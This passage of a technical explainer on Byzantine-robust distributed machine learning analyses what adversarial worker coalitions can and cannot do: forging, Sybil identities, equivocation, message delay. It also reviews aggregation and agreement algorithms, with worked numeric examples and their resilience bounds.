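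A changing corrupted set makes more sense for an attacker who keeps losing machines and gaining others. Someone who runs malware on phones or volunteers' computers can be in this position, because the devices they control change as some become infected and owners clean others. In the largest phone systems, the server seldom selects the same phone twice, so it has little chance to build a record of each one even if the coalition never changes.

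## What an omniscient coalition is still assumed unable to do

Every guarantee described so far assumes limits on what the coalition can do, even where it assumes none on what the coalition knows. The coalition can't alter honest workers' messages or create new workers, and it controls fewer than half of all workers. Most theorems also assume that the server follows the algorithm. If any of these assumptions fails, the guarantee no longer holds or needs a different algorithm.

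The word "omnipotent" is a poor guide to these limits, because authors use it differently. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call their adversary "not omnipotent" although it can delay messages. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated PCA and Low Rank Column-wise Sensing* (2023) uses the same phrase for an adversary that can't. Mengoli and colleagues describe the attackers of classical distributed computing as omnipotent and those of machine learning as omniscient. But even the classical attackers had limits, since Lamport, Shostak and Pease assumed in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that every message arrives as its sender wrote it, according to lecture notes from Imperial College London.

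### Altering and forging messages

An authenticated channel lets the receiver check who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. Without one, the server can't distinguish an attacker who controls a worker's connection from one who controls the worker. Suppose four of 20 workers are corrupted, and the attacker also controls a router that carries the updates of six honest workers. It can replace all six updates, so the server receives ten false vectors. The designer then has to count those six workers as Byzantine, which makes f = 10, and no aggregation rule has a guarantee when half the workers are Byzantine. If the attacker could only read the six updates, f would stay at four, because the theorems already assume that the attacker can read them.

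Authentication usually relies on keys. Two machines can share a secret key, which the sender uses to compute a short tag from each message and the receiver uses to check the tag. With a digital signature, the sender uses a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. When there is no server, it matters that a signature can prove to third parties who sent a message, which a tag can't do because the receiver could have computed it too. With either method, anyone who steals an honest worker's key can send messages in its name, so that worker also counts towards f.

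### Creating identities

Authentication shows that two messages came from the same key, but not that two keys belong to different people. Suppose there are 80 honest workers and an attacker with 20 machines. If the attacker registers another 60 names for its machines, it controls 80 of 160 apparent workers, and the condition f < n/2 no longer holds.

Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, without a central authority, one participant can always pose as several, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. For example, a system could make every worker solve a hard puzzle, but a machine ten times as powerful as the others could pass for ten workers. And unless all the puzzles must be solved at the same time, one machine can solve them in turn under different names.

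A central authority can issue certificates, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority must give each participant exactly one identity, which in practice requires a manual or in-person check. The authority must also find and revoke stolen identities. A group of hospitals can do this. In an open run like Covenant-72B's, a bound on f is a guess about how many accounts an attacker will open.

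### Why half is the limit

Suppose 20 workers train a model with one parameter, and all of them follow the algorithm exactly. The value 0 best fits the data of ten workers, and 100 best fits the data of the other ten. The right answer is 0 if the first ten are honest and 100 if the others are. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so its answer is wrong by at least 50 in one of them. This error grows with the gap between the two values, which is why, as Boudou and colleagues note, no error bound can hold in general once f reaches n/2. The coalition can cause this error without knowing the honest messages, and its own messages look normal.

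With nine Byzantine workers, any two groups of 11 that might be the honest workers share at least two members. If the averages of the two groups are far apart, the shared members must be far from at least one average, so at least one group is widely spread. The definition of (f, κ)-robustness allows a larger error for that group. The guarantee weakens as the overlap, n − 2f, shrinks. For 20 workers, the lower bound on κ given earlier rises from 1/3 with four Byzantine workers to 4.5 with nine, and with ten no finite κ is possible.

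### Paying workers to agree

The argument for the limit of one half depends on honest workers holding data that the server can't check. Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, consider a different arrangement, in which the server chooses the loss function itself and pays workers to compute its gradient. All honest workers then report nearly the same vector, within a distance Δ of the true gradient. Each round works like this:

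1. The server announces the current model and a threshold η, which is at least 2.
2. Each worker reports a gradient.
3. If any two reports are more than ηΔ apart, the server rejects the round, leaves the model unchanged and pays nobody.
4. Otherwise it pays everybody and updates the model using an estimate such as the average of the reports.

A single honest worker is enough to limit the error, because every report the server accepts must be within ηΔ of the honest worker's report, and so within (η + 1)Δ of the true gradient. But a single attacker can also stop training by sending nonsense in every round. The method therefore relies on the attacker wanting to be paid as well as to do damage, rather than on an honest majority.

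It also assumes that the attacker knows the true gradient but not the random error in the honest report, so the attacker isn't fully omniscient. With η = 2 and one honest worker, the server always accepts a false report within Δ of the true gradient and never accepts one more than 3Δ away. Between those distances, the attacker risks losing its payment. If it could read the honest report first, it could place its own exactly 2Δ from it and always be paid.

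The server starts with a loose threshold, so it accepts most rounds, and tightens it as the gradient shrinks and errors matter more. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues prove that the smallest expected squared gradient over T rounds falls at a rate of order (ln T)/√T, almost as fast as in ordinary training. The proof assumes that the server knows the length of the current gradient and how the attacker weighs damage against payment. In experiments with one honest worker and one attacker, the changing threshold outperformed every fixed one they tried, including on an image classifier with 11 million parameters.

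A more serious restriction is that the attacker plans only one round at a time. Within a round, pushing the model one way does as much damage as pushing it the opposite way, so the proof treats the attacker's errors as averaging out to zero. An attacker that plans across rounds could push the same way every time, as in "A Little Is Enough". With η = 2, it could send a vector each round that is wrong by Δ in the same direction, and the server would accept and pay for every one. If the server averages this report with one honest report, its estimate has a constant error of Δ/2, and training stalls when the true gradient's norm is still about Δ/2. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues leave attackers of this kind to future work.

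### Removing the server

*Giskard* gives two reasons for avoiding a central server. The server can be used to attack participants' privacy, and whoever runs it decides the training objective, the model and the aggregation rule. But when every node combines the vectors itself, the coalition can equivocate by sending different vectors to different nodes.

Suppose three honest nodes, A, B and C, hold the values 0, 1 and 2, and a fourth node, D, is corrupted. Each honest node applies a trimmed mean with f = 1. D sends 5 to A, which drops 0 and 5 and gets 1.5. It sends −5 to C, which drops −5 and 2 and gets 0.5. Both results are reasonable, but A and C now have different models, so they will compute their next gradients at different points.

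El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that honest nodes need to agree only approximately. They can exchange vectors repeatedly until they are as close together as required, provided that their average doesn't move by more than a fixed multiple of their original disagreement. One of their methods tolerates equivocation and needs n ≥ 6f + 1. In their tests, it was at most 1.7 times slower than training without protection when the nodes had similar data. Their other method prevents equivocation and needs only n ≥ 3f + 1, but it was more than ten times slower. They also describe an earlier system, ByzSGD, which keeps the server but runs several copies of it, and tolerates corruption of up to a third of the copies and a third of the workers.

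### Reliable broadcast among four nodes

The slower method relies on reliable broadcast, which Gabriel Bracha introduced in the 1980s. A node accepts a value only when enough other nodes confirm it. Decentralized Thoughts' *Living with Asynchrony* (2020) sets out the rules, which for four nodes with at most one corrupted are as follows:

1. The sender sends its value to every node.
2. Each node repeats ("echoes") the value it received to every node. It does this only once per broadcast.
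3. A node votes for a value when it has received echoes of that value from three nodes, or votes for it from two.
4. A node accepts a value when it has received votes for it from three nodes.

A node's own echoes and votes count towards these totals. Suppose D sends 5 to A and B, and −5 to C. A and B echo 5, and C echoes −5. The value −5 can get at most two echoes, from C and D, so no honest node votes for it. The value 5 has two honest echoes, and D can supply a third.

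Suppose D echoes 5 only to A. A then has three echoes and votes for 5. If D does nothing more, A's vote is the only one, and nobody accepts anything. If D also sends B a vote for 5, B has two votes and adds its own. C then has votes from A and B, so it also votes for 5, even though D sent it −5. All three honest nodes now have three votes and accept 5. D can choose whether they accept 5 or nothing, but it can't make them accept different values.

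This works because any two groups of three nodes out of four share at least two members. At least one of those is honest, and an honest node echoes only one value, so two values can't both receive three echoes. In general, two groups of n − f nodes share at least n − 2f members, which is more than f whenever n > 3f.

The protocol sends a lot of data because every echo and vote contains the whole vector. With 20 nodes, a single broadcast takes 20 + 400 + 400 = 820 copies. For a model with a billion two-byte parameters, that is about 1.6 terabytes, and every node has to broadcast in every round. For long messages, Locher and Shoup (2024) reduced this to about 1.5n copies (here 30, or 60 gigabytes) plus some short messages.

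### What signatures add

Reliable broadcast needs authenticated channels but no signatures. Without signatures, f must be below n/3 even in a synchronous network. Lecture notes from Imperial College London explain this with three generals, and the same argument applies to three nodes. Suppose A sends B the value 5, and C tells B that A sent C the value −5. B can't tell whether C is lying or A sent two different values, so B has to accept 5 in case A is honest. But if A is corrupted and did send both values, C has the same reason to accept −5, and B and C end up with different values when they are required to agree.

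Signatures remove the ambiguity, because C now has to show A's signature on −5 and can't forge it. If C has one, A has signed two different values, and B and C can both discard them. Lamport and colleagues proved that in a synchronous network, signed messages allow agreement with any number of traitors. Robust aggregation still needs an honest majority, so the limit for learning becomes f < n/2, as with a trusted server.

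With signatures, a system needs 2f + 1 machines instead of 3f + 1 to tolerate f Byzantine ones. According to lecture slides from EPFL (2024), 3f + 1 requires 33–50% more hardware. If messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, signatures don't raise the limit on Byzantine machines above n/3.

| Arrangement | Condition | Most corrupted nodes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted server | f < n/2 | 9 |
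| No server, signatures, synchronous network | f < n/2 | 9 |
| No server, no signatures | f < n/3 | 6 |
| No server, no bound on message delay | f < n/3 | 6 |
| *Giskard* | f < n/4 | 4 |
| El-Mhamdi and colleagues, faster method | n ≥ 6f + 1 | 3 |

### Proof of equivocation instead of a vote

*Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) uses signatures to punish equivocation instead of preventing it. Every node signs its vector, and the nodes pass on everything they receive. Two signatures from the same key on different vectors for the same round prove that the key's owner equivocated. Anyone can check this proof, so each node that receives it excludes the key permanently, without a vote. A node that has already computed its aggregate recomputes it without the excluded vector.

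Honest nodes may therefore disagree for a while. Once they hold the same vectors and the same proofs, they get the same result, however many nodes are Byzantine. The result has to be identical to the last digit because a tiny rounding difference can change which vectors the aggregation rule, MultiKrum, selects. If MultiKrum averages five vectors and two candidates for the last place differ by 1 in some coordinate, choosing the other one changes the output by 0.2 in that coordinate. Gillespie therefore uses whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same answer on every machine. A prototype with ten nodes, three of them Byzantine, passed all 16 tests. In one test, the network split into three parts, and the nodes reached the same result after it was reconnected.

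The method guarantees that honest nodes agree, but not that their answer is good. A Byzantine node that sends everyone the same harmful vector leaves no evidence, and only MultiKrum, which requires at least 2f + 3 vectors, limits the damage. An attacker who steals an honest node's key can sign two vectors with it and have that node permanently excluded. Gillespie leaves it to the authority that issues the keys to prevent fake identities. The claim that the method needs no consensus applies only to a single round of training.

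### Unlimited knowledge and unlimited computing power

An adversary that knew everything would know the honest workers' private keys and could sign messages as any of them. A definition of omniscience therefore has to exclude the keys, as Gorbunov and colleagues do explicitly. Excluding them isn't enough if the adversary has unlimited computing power, because it could try every possible private key until it found the one that matches a worker's public key. Trying 2¹²⁸ keys at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years, so theorems that use signatures or encryption assume an adversary with limited computing power. Even that adversary could forge signatures if it had a good enough algorithm. Gillespie's prototype, for example, uses Ed25519 signatures, which a large enough quantum computer could forge.

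Other guarantees hold however much the adversary can compute. Examples include an (f, κ) bound, Bracha's protocol (if the channels are authenticated), and secret sharing, which *Giskard* uses to keep updates private. To share the number 7 among three machines, a participant picks a random line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x, and gives the machines its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two machines can reconstruct the line and find the 7. (Real systems use remainder arithmetic so that a single value reveals nothing.) The version *Giskard* uses is secure against unlimited computing power if fewer than a third of the machines are corrupted.

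*Giskard* as a whole still assumes an adversary with limited computing power, because the shares travel over the internet and need encrypted, authenticated connections. It finds the median of each coordinate by asking every participant whether its value is below some number, counting the answers in secret and adjusting the number. Small committees do the counting and check that each answer is 0 or 1, so a Byzantine participant can change a count by at most one. If 20 of 100 participants are Byzantine, then whatever the coalition knows, the result lies between the 31st and 51st lowest of the 80 honest values, apart from rounding and privacy noise.

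The median alone would tolerate any f below n/2. The limit of n/4 comes from the method the committees use to multiply secret numbers and from the need to keep the fraction of corrupted machines in every committee low. *Giskard* also relies on static corruption, meaning that the adversary chooses its machines before the committees are drawn. Otherwise, the adversary could concentrate on a single committee.

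### Forcing workers to compute correctly

Cryptography can even take away the power that defines a Byzantine worker, which is to send any vector it likes. The proofs that Boudou and colleagues recommend for this, mentioned earlier, are zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In outline, the method would work like this:

1. Before training, each worker publishes a commitment to its data. This is a short string that reveals nothing about the data but prevents the worker from changing them later.
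2. In each round, the worker computes the gradient at the current model on the committed data.
3. It sends the gradient with a proof that it did this calculation correctly.
4. The server checks the proof and rejects the gradient if the proof fails.

The proof also has to cover which examples the worker uses, or a corrupted worker could pick the most damaging batch in each round. Even a coalition that reads every honest message can then only send the prescribed gradient or send nothing in any round. The remaining threat is data poisoning, because the coalition can still commit to harmful data at the start, and robust aggregation has to deal with that. Unlike the random audits described earlier, these proofs don't require anyone else to see a worker's data, so hospitals could use them.

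The main obstacle is proving time. Kaizen, the system introduced in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, 1,000 steps would take more than ten days to prove. *zkLLMPoT* also reports that proving a model was trained with differential privacy can take around 100 hours on CIFAR10. Another system, zkDL, needs less than a minute per step for a network with 200 million parameters, according to a 2023 announcement carried by the cryptographers' association IACR.

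Proving that someone evaluated a model correctly takes much less computation. In Liang and colleagues' method, a developer commits to a finished language model, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't tune the model to the auditor's texts. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) and *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) apply proofs of evaluation to federated learning.

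| System | What it proves | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step of VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| zkDL | One training step, 200 million parameters | Under 1 minute |
| Liang and colleagues | Evaluation of a language model, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds (main operations only) |
| *ZK-HybridFL* | Evaluation of a small recurrent network on ten examples | About 44 seconds |
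| *ZKP-FedEval* | Evaluation of a digit classifier on one client's data | 0.4–0.5 seconds |

Checking a proof takes under half a second for the language models and about 0.3 seconds for the digit classifier. But a proof of evaluation doesn't show how the model was trained, so it can't stop a worker from sending a false gradient. Preventing that would take a proof of the gradient calculation itself, which Liang and colleagues consider impractical for large language models with current techniques.

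## How much control over message delay the coalition is given

Some theorists let the coalition delay honest workers' messages but not alter or forge them. Authentication doesn't help against delay, because a delayed message still arrives unchanged and under its sender's name. But a message that arrives after the server has finished the round has no effect. How much harm the delays do depends on the network and on whether the coalition can read the messages before choosing which to delay.

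### Three kinds of network

In a synchronous network, the server can tell when a round is over. If honest workers also finish their calculations on time, any worker that has not responded by then must be faulty.

In an asynchronous network, a message may take any finite time to arrive, so the server can't tell by waiting whether a silent worker is Byzantine or its message is delayed. Since the f Byzantine workers may never send anything, the server can safely wait for only n − f messages from the n workers, and f of those may be Byzantine. With 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, a synchronous server receives all 16 honest messages, while an asynchronous one stops after 16 messages, of which as few as 12 may be honest.

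A partially synchronous network falls between the synchronous and asynchronous cases. In one common version, message delays have no limit until some unknown time, then stay within a fixed limit. Nodes can lengthen their deadlines until honest messages arrive in time. Until then, they may treat slow workers as faulty, so a training run that ends before that point has only the asynchronous guarantee.

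Even the asynchronous adversary of El-Mhamdi and colleagues must eventually deliver honest messages. Otherwise it could hold back so many that the server never received n − f, and training would stop. Eventual delivery ensures that each round ends, but not that every honest worker influences the model. Nodes ignore messages that arrive after they have collected enough, so the coalition can keep the data of the same f honest workers out of the model by delaying their messages in every round.

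### Choosing which message to delay

Suppose nine honest workers hold the values 1 to 9, which average 5, and a tenth worker is Byzantine. The server averages the first nine messages it receives. If the coalition delays only the message containing 9, the other honest values average 4.5. The Byzantine worker can also send 4.5, which makes the server's average 4.5 instead of 5 although no worker has sent a suspicious value.

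A scheduler that can't read the messages can't single out the 9. If it delays a random honest message each round, it shifts the average by about 0.28, but up as often as down. Over 100 rounds with the same values, its shifts typically add up to about 3, compared with 50 for a scheduler that can read the messages.

Knowledge also matters when the server uses a robust rule. Suppose the Byzantine worker sends 1 and the server takes a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end.

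| What the coalition does | Server's result |
|---|---|
| Sends a false 1, delays nothing | 4.5 |
| Sends a false 1, delays a random honest message | 4.44 on average |
| Sends a false 1, delays the 9 | 4 |

In this example, delay doubles the error, but only if the coalition knows what to delay.

Encryption would hide the values but not who sent them. When workers have different data, the worker with the highest value in one round may well have it in the next. A coalition that once learns which worker this is can keep delaying it without reading its messages. When all workers have similar data, the highest value comes from a different worker each time, and encryption removes most of the coalition's advantage.

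A coalition that controls delay also avoids the timing problem described earlier, in which an attacker who waits for the honest updates may miss the deadline. It can read the honest messages and deliver its own before releasing the honest ones.

A coalition without this control can still gain by being early. Some servers save time by using only the first k updates to arrive. Yan, Chaudhari and Kleinrock (2024), in *dSTAR*, point out that Byzantine workers can always be among the first, since they can reply whenever they want. In their simulation, about 35% of 25 workers were Byzantine and the server initially waited for eight updates, so Byzantine workers could have supplied all of them. To prevent this, the server checks each update against a gradient computed on its own data. Rounds averaged 3.79 seconds, against 7.62 when the server waited for every worker. A coalition that replies this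 early can't have read the honest updates, so it has to estimate them.

### Why exact agreement is impossible

In a decentralised system, it would be convenient if all honest nodes ended each round with exactly the same vector. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee this in an asynchronous network if even one node may stop working. Their theorem covers a much easier task, in which the nodes only have to agree on 0 or 1 and none of them lies. The proof has three steps:

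1. At least one starting position leaves the result open. Suppose instead that every position fixed the result. Take a position that leads to 0 and turn it into one that leads to 1 by changing one node's input at a time. At some point, changing a single node's input changes the result. But if that node stops before sending anything, the others can't tell the two positions apart, so they must reach the same result in both.
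2. From any open position, the scheduler can deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still leave the result open. Otherwise the result would depend on a single node's next step. If that node stopped at that moment, the others would have to decide without knowing which step it had taken.
3. By repeating the second step, the scheduler eventually delivers every message but never lets the nodes decide.

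No node fails in the run that this proof constructs, but the nodes can't decide because any of them might have failed. Fischer and colleagues also describe a protocol that works if a majority of nodes are working at the start and none stops later, so the difficulty comes from the possibility that a node fails during the run.

The scheduler needs detailed knowledge to find an order of delivery that keeps the result undecided. Ordinary network delays are unlikely to produce such an order for long. Fischer and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't make the problem unsolvable in practice. One way around the theorem is to require a decision with probability 1 rather than in every execution. Nodes can then toss coins that the scheduler can't predict, which is another case where hidden randomness helps.

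### Averaging agreement

Training doesn't need exact agreement, as mentioned earlier. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the weaker task that it does need averaging agreement. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two honest nodes' starting vectors. A deterministic algorithm achieves C-averaging agreement if, for any whole number N that the designer chooses,

- the honest nodes' final vectors are within Δ/2ᴺ of one another
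- the average of those final vectors is within C·Δ of the average of the starting vectors.

An older task, approximate agreement, also requires the final vectors to lie in the region spanned by the honest ones. With d parameters, the standard method needs more than f(d + 2) nodes to tolerate f Byzantine nodes, so tolerating one in training a model with a million parameters would take more than a million nodes.

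The main theorem of El-Mhamdi and colleagues is that averaging agreement and decentralised training are equivalent. Given an algorithm for averaging agreement, nodes can train a model by repeating these steps:

1. Each node computes a gradient at its own model.
2. The nodes run averaging agreement on their gradients, with increasing precision as training proceeds.
3. Each node updates its model.
4. The nodes run averaging agreement on their models, which at least halves the largest difference between them.

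Let K be the largest distance between two honest nodes' true gradients at the same model. After enough rounds, the honest nodes' models are nearly identical, and the gradient of the average honest loss has a root-mean-square length of at most about C·K.

For the converse, we can give node i the loss ½‖θ − xᵢ‖², where xᵢ is its starting vector. The average loss is lowest at the average of the xᵢ, which is 5 for the nine honest workers in the example. An algorithm that can train a model can therefore find an average, so a lower limit on C applies to every training algorithm that has to work for all honest data.

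If all honest nodes have the same data, K is zero. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that the nodes can then skip the second step and still make the gradient as small as they like. A coalition that controls delay can slow this kind of training but cannot make it permanently less accurate.

The nodes return the model from a random round, which they choose with a seed fixed in advance. The proof treats this choice as independent of what the coalition does, but Byzantine nodes also have the seed, so the coalition could work out which round will count and save its most damaging behaviour for it. Drawing the round number after training, as in the random audits described earlier, would prevent this.

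### Two algorithms and the nodes they need

Minimum-diameter averaging is one of two algorithms that El-Mhamdi and colleagues give for averaging agreement. Each node waits for n − f vectors, finds the group of n − 2f with the smallest maximum distance between any two vectors, and averages that group. Honest nodes may receive different vectors, but each repetition multiplies the largest disagreement between them by at most 4f/(n − 2f). This factor is less than 1 only if n > 6f, and with fewer nodes the coalition can stop the algorithm from converging.

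The other algorithm combines reliable broadcast with the trimmed mean. Reliable broadcast prevents equivocation, and further messages ensure that any two honest nodes have at least n − f vectors in common. After trimming, each repetition multiplies the disagreement in any coordinate by at most f/(n − 2f), which is less than 1 if n > 3f.

Both algorithms need fewer nodes in a synchronous network, because every honest message arrives in time.

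| Algorithm | Asynchronous | Most Byzantine nodes out of 20 | Synchronous | Most Byzantine nodes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | n ≥ 6f + 1 | 3 | n ≥ 4f + 1 | 4 |
| Reliable broadcast and trimmed mean | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 6 | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 9 |

The 2f + 1 figure depends on signatures or some other way to prevent equivocation, because reliable broadcast without signatures needs more than 3f nodes.

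No asynchronous algorithm can work with n ≤ 3f. The proof by El-Mhamdi and colleagues divides the honest nodes into two groups of at most f and delays every message between the groups. Suppose three of nine nodes are Byzantine, the three honest nodes in the first group hold 0, and the three in the second hold 1. The Byzantine nodes send 0 to the first group and 1 to the second. Each node in the first group receives six 0s, counting its own. It can't wait for more, because the three nodes it hasn't heard from may be Byzantine and never send anything. It can't rule out that every honest node holds 0, so it has to settle on 0. The second group has to settle on 1 for the same reason.

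Signatures don't remove the limit, because they would expose the coalition's lie only after the nodes had decided. A trusted server doesn't remove it either, because the server might receive messages from only three honest nodes and three Byzantine ones. Letting the coalition control delay therefore lowers the tolerable share of Byzantine workers from just under half to just under a third, even with a server.

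These algorithms also slow training down. The slowdowns given earlier, at most 1.7 times for minimum-diameter averaging and just over ten times for the other method, were for ten nodes with similar data. When the nodes' data differed, the first slowdown nearly tripled and the second doubled, because the nodes also had to agree on their gradients. Small models slowed down the most. The tests measured speed on machines in one cluster with fast connections, so they don't show how well the methods resist someone who delays messages on purpose.

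Minimum-diameter averaging also scales poorly. If f is a fixed share of the n nodes, the time needed to find the tightest group grows exponentially with n. A faster variant has each node drop the f vectors farthest from its own, but it requires n ≥ 7f + 1.

### What delay costs in accuracy

The lower limits on C show how much more harm a coalition can do by delaying messages as well as lying. In another example with ten nodes, one node is Byzantine and each node waits for nine messages. Seven honest nodes hold 0 and two hold 1, so the honest average is 2/9. The Byzantine node claims to hold 0 and delays the messages of one node that holds 1.

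Each of the seven nodes holding 0 then sees eight 0s and a single 1. The 1 might come from the Byzantine node, and the missing value might be another 0. All the honest nodes would then hold 0, and the definition would require the output to be exactly 0. So these seven nodes must output 0, and the other two must agree with them. The error is 2/9 of the distance between the honest values, and no asynchronous algorithm can guarantee a smaller one. The general formula for this fraction is (h + 2f − q)/h, where q is the number of messages each node waits for.

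In a synchronous network, both 1s would arrive, and the nodes could infer that at least one came from an honest node. The coalition can mislead them only if a single honest node holds 1, and the lower limit on the error is then f/h, or 1/9. Delay therefore doubles the smallest error that an algorithm can guarantee, which quadruples the squared gradient in the training bound. But the coalition has to delay a node that holds 1. A scheduler choosing at random would delay a 0 seven times out of nine, and both 1s would arrive.

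Minimum-diameter averaging has a weaker guarantee. The first repetition can shift the average by up to 25/72 of Δ. Each repetition halves the disagreement, and with it the bound on the next shift, so the total shift is at most 25/72 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 25/36 of Δ. The table compares this bound with the lower limits.

| Ten nodes, one Byzantine | Asynchronous, waiting for 9 | Synchronous, receiving 10 |
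|---|---|---|
| No algorithm can guarantee less than | 2/9 = 0.22 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging guarantees | 25/36 = 0.69 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

If the honest values range from 1 to 9, a shift of 25/36 of the range is about 5.6, enough to move the average from 5 to below the lowest honest value. With many nodes and very few Byzantine ones, the guarantee is much better and comes within a factor of 1.5 of the lower limit.

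For models with many parameters, the trimmed-mean method has a constant of 4f/√h, or 1.33 with ten nodes, so it tolerates more Byzantine nodes but guarantees less accuracy. With a single parameter, the proof gives a constant of 2f/h, or 2/9, which is the best possible.

Approximate agreement can be useful even when the coalition can't delay messages. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, assume synchronous rounds and reliable broadcast. Exact agreement is then possible, but tolerating f Byzantine nodes takes f + 1 rounds, which is slow when f is large. They want nodes to approximate the geometric median of the honest vectors instead of the average, but they prove that minimum-diameter averaging may never converge if the geometric median simply replaces the average in it.

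The paper's own algorithm does converge. Each node trims the extreme values in every coordinate, which leaves a box that must lie within the honest range. It then draws a second box around the geometric medians of every group of nodes that might be the honest ones, and moves to the midpoint of the overlap between the two boxes. The error can be up to 2√d times the unavoidable uncertainty about which nodes are honest, where d is the number of parameters. For a million parameters that factor is 2,000, so the guarantee is weak for large models. In tests with ten nodes, one of them Byzantine, the algorithm reached more than 78% accuracy in every setting.

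### Updating the model after every message

A server can avoid waiting by updating the model whenever a gradient arrives, but many gradients will then be stale, meaning that the worker computed them on a version of the model that the server has since changed. Staleness usually arises without any attacker. Zhou, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018) note in *Distributed asynchronous optimization with unbounded delays* that delays quickly add up in large computing grids when a node is saturated.

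*Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) introduces Kardam, the first asynchronous SGD algorithm designed for Byzantine workers. The paper assumes the coalition has full knowledge of the system. It proves that a server can't be resilient if delays are unbounded and the server accepts any number of gradients in a row from one worker, because a fast Byzantine worker could then supply every update.

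Kardam therefore limits how often it accepts gradients from each worker. It rejects a gradient if accepting it would let any f workers supply more than f of the last 2f + 1 updates. If any worker supplied two of those updates, some group of f workers would exceed the limit, so every 2f + 1 successive updates must come from 2f + 1 different workers. With ten workers and f = 3, every seven successive updates must come from seven different workers, so the server still has to wait for slow workers. Damaskinos and colleagues leave open whether the rule is too strict.

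A second filter in Kardam rejects gradients that change unusually fast as the model moves, but it seems to work badly. *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) confirmed that Kardam rejected every false gradient, but found that it also rejected nearly 99% of the honest ones. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) reports that Kardam rejected honest and false gradients at about the same rate. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) calls Kardam's threat model weak, even though the coalition knows everything. A threat model that grants full knowledge can still be weak if it restricts the coalition's timing and numbers too much.

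The method of Xie and colleagues removes most of those restrictions. Workers can be anonymous, their delays can be unlimited, and most of them can be Byzantine. In exchange, the server needs a small trusted dataset. It computes its own gradient v on these data, rescales each incoming gradient g to the same length, and accepts it if

γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε,

where γ is the learning rate and ρ and ε set how strict the test is. In other words, the new gradient must point in roughly the same direction as the server's own. This avoids the impossibility result of Damaskinos and colleagues, because the server no longer depends on workers alone for information.

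Xie and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR10 with ten workers and 2,500 trusted images. Training still made progress when eight workers sent their gradients reversed and multiplied by ten, although the server rejected about half of the honest gradients. They drew every delay at random, so the coalition never chose whom to delay. Reversed gradients are also easy to recognise, whereas a coalition that knew v could send gradients that barely pass the test.

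*Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates* (Paul, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs neither trusted data nor waiting. The server has a worker report how steeply the loss changes in a given direction. It keeps a running average of each worker's reports and uses the sign of that average to decide which way to move the model. The distance is fixed, so a false report can reverse a step but can't lengthen it. On handwritten digits with 24% Byzantine workers, the model reached 80% accuracy in 11 to 37 seconds, compared with 223 to 420 seconds for the fastest method based on robust aggregation.

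This speed depends on the assumption, in the theorems of Paul and colleagues, that every worker is equally likely to send the next answer. The server can correct for unequal rates only if it knows them. Staleness must also stay below some finite level in each run. Suppose 24 of 100 workers are Byzantine, and the coalition can slow the honest ones to a quarter of their normal speed. Only 19 honest answers then arrive for every 24 Byzantine ones, so the coalition outvotes the honest workers. The random order of arrival serves the same purpose as Kardam's limit on successive updates, but a coalition that controls the network can change that order.

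| Method | Delay of honest messages | Who the server or node hears | Other main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and colleagues | Any finite delay, chosen by the coalition | The coalition decides which n − f arrive first | n > 3f or n > 6f |
| Damaskinos and colleagues | Unbounded | 2f + 1 different workers in any 2f + 1 updates | More than 3f + 1 workers, with known identities |
| Xie and colleagues | Unbounded | Anyone | Trusted data on the server |
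| Paul and colleagues | Finite in each run | Workers in random order | Honest majority, in the simplest design |
| Cambus and colleagues | Within the round | Every honest node | f below n/3 |

### Data centres and the open internet

The synchronous assumption suits a data centre, where one company owns the machines and the network, can measure normal delays and can set a generous deadline. An attacker who has taken over a few workers might slow others by flooding a shared link, but would find it hard to delay one particular message at the right moment. If the attacker might control a network switch, the designer has to assume adversarial delay.

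When a data centre gives up fixed rounds to save time, it is reasonable to treat delays as natural, though natural delays can still do harm. In federated learning, a phone with a poor connection may belong to someone whose data differ from most people's. If the phone keeps missing the deadline, the model loses those data just as it would if a coalition had delayed the phone's messages.

On the open internet, messages between volunteers cross networks that nobody in the project controls. An internet provider, or someone who floods a participant's connection, can delay the messages of chosen participants. In a run like Covenant-72B, where participants can find one another's uploads, an attacker may also be able to read an update before deciding whether to delay the next one. The asynchronous assumption covers these cases, but it lowers the number of Byzantine nodes that training can tolerate.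 For a run with 330 nodes, like Agora, the limit falls from 164 to 109.

Partial synchrony describes the internet's usual behaviour better, since most messages arrive quickly and outages end. It also makes exact agreement possible, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues think reaching it takes too many resources for models with billions of parameters.

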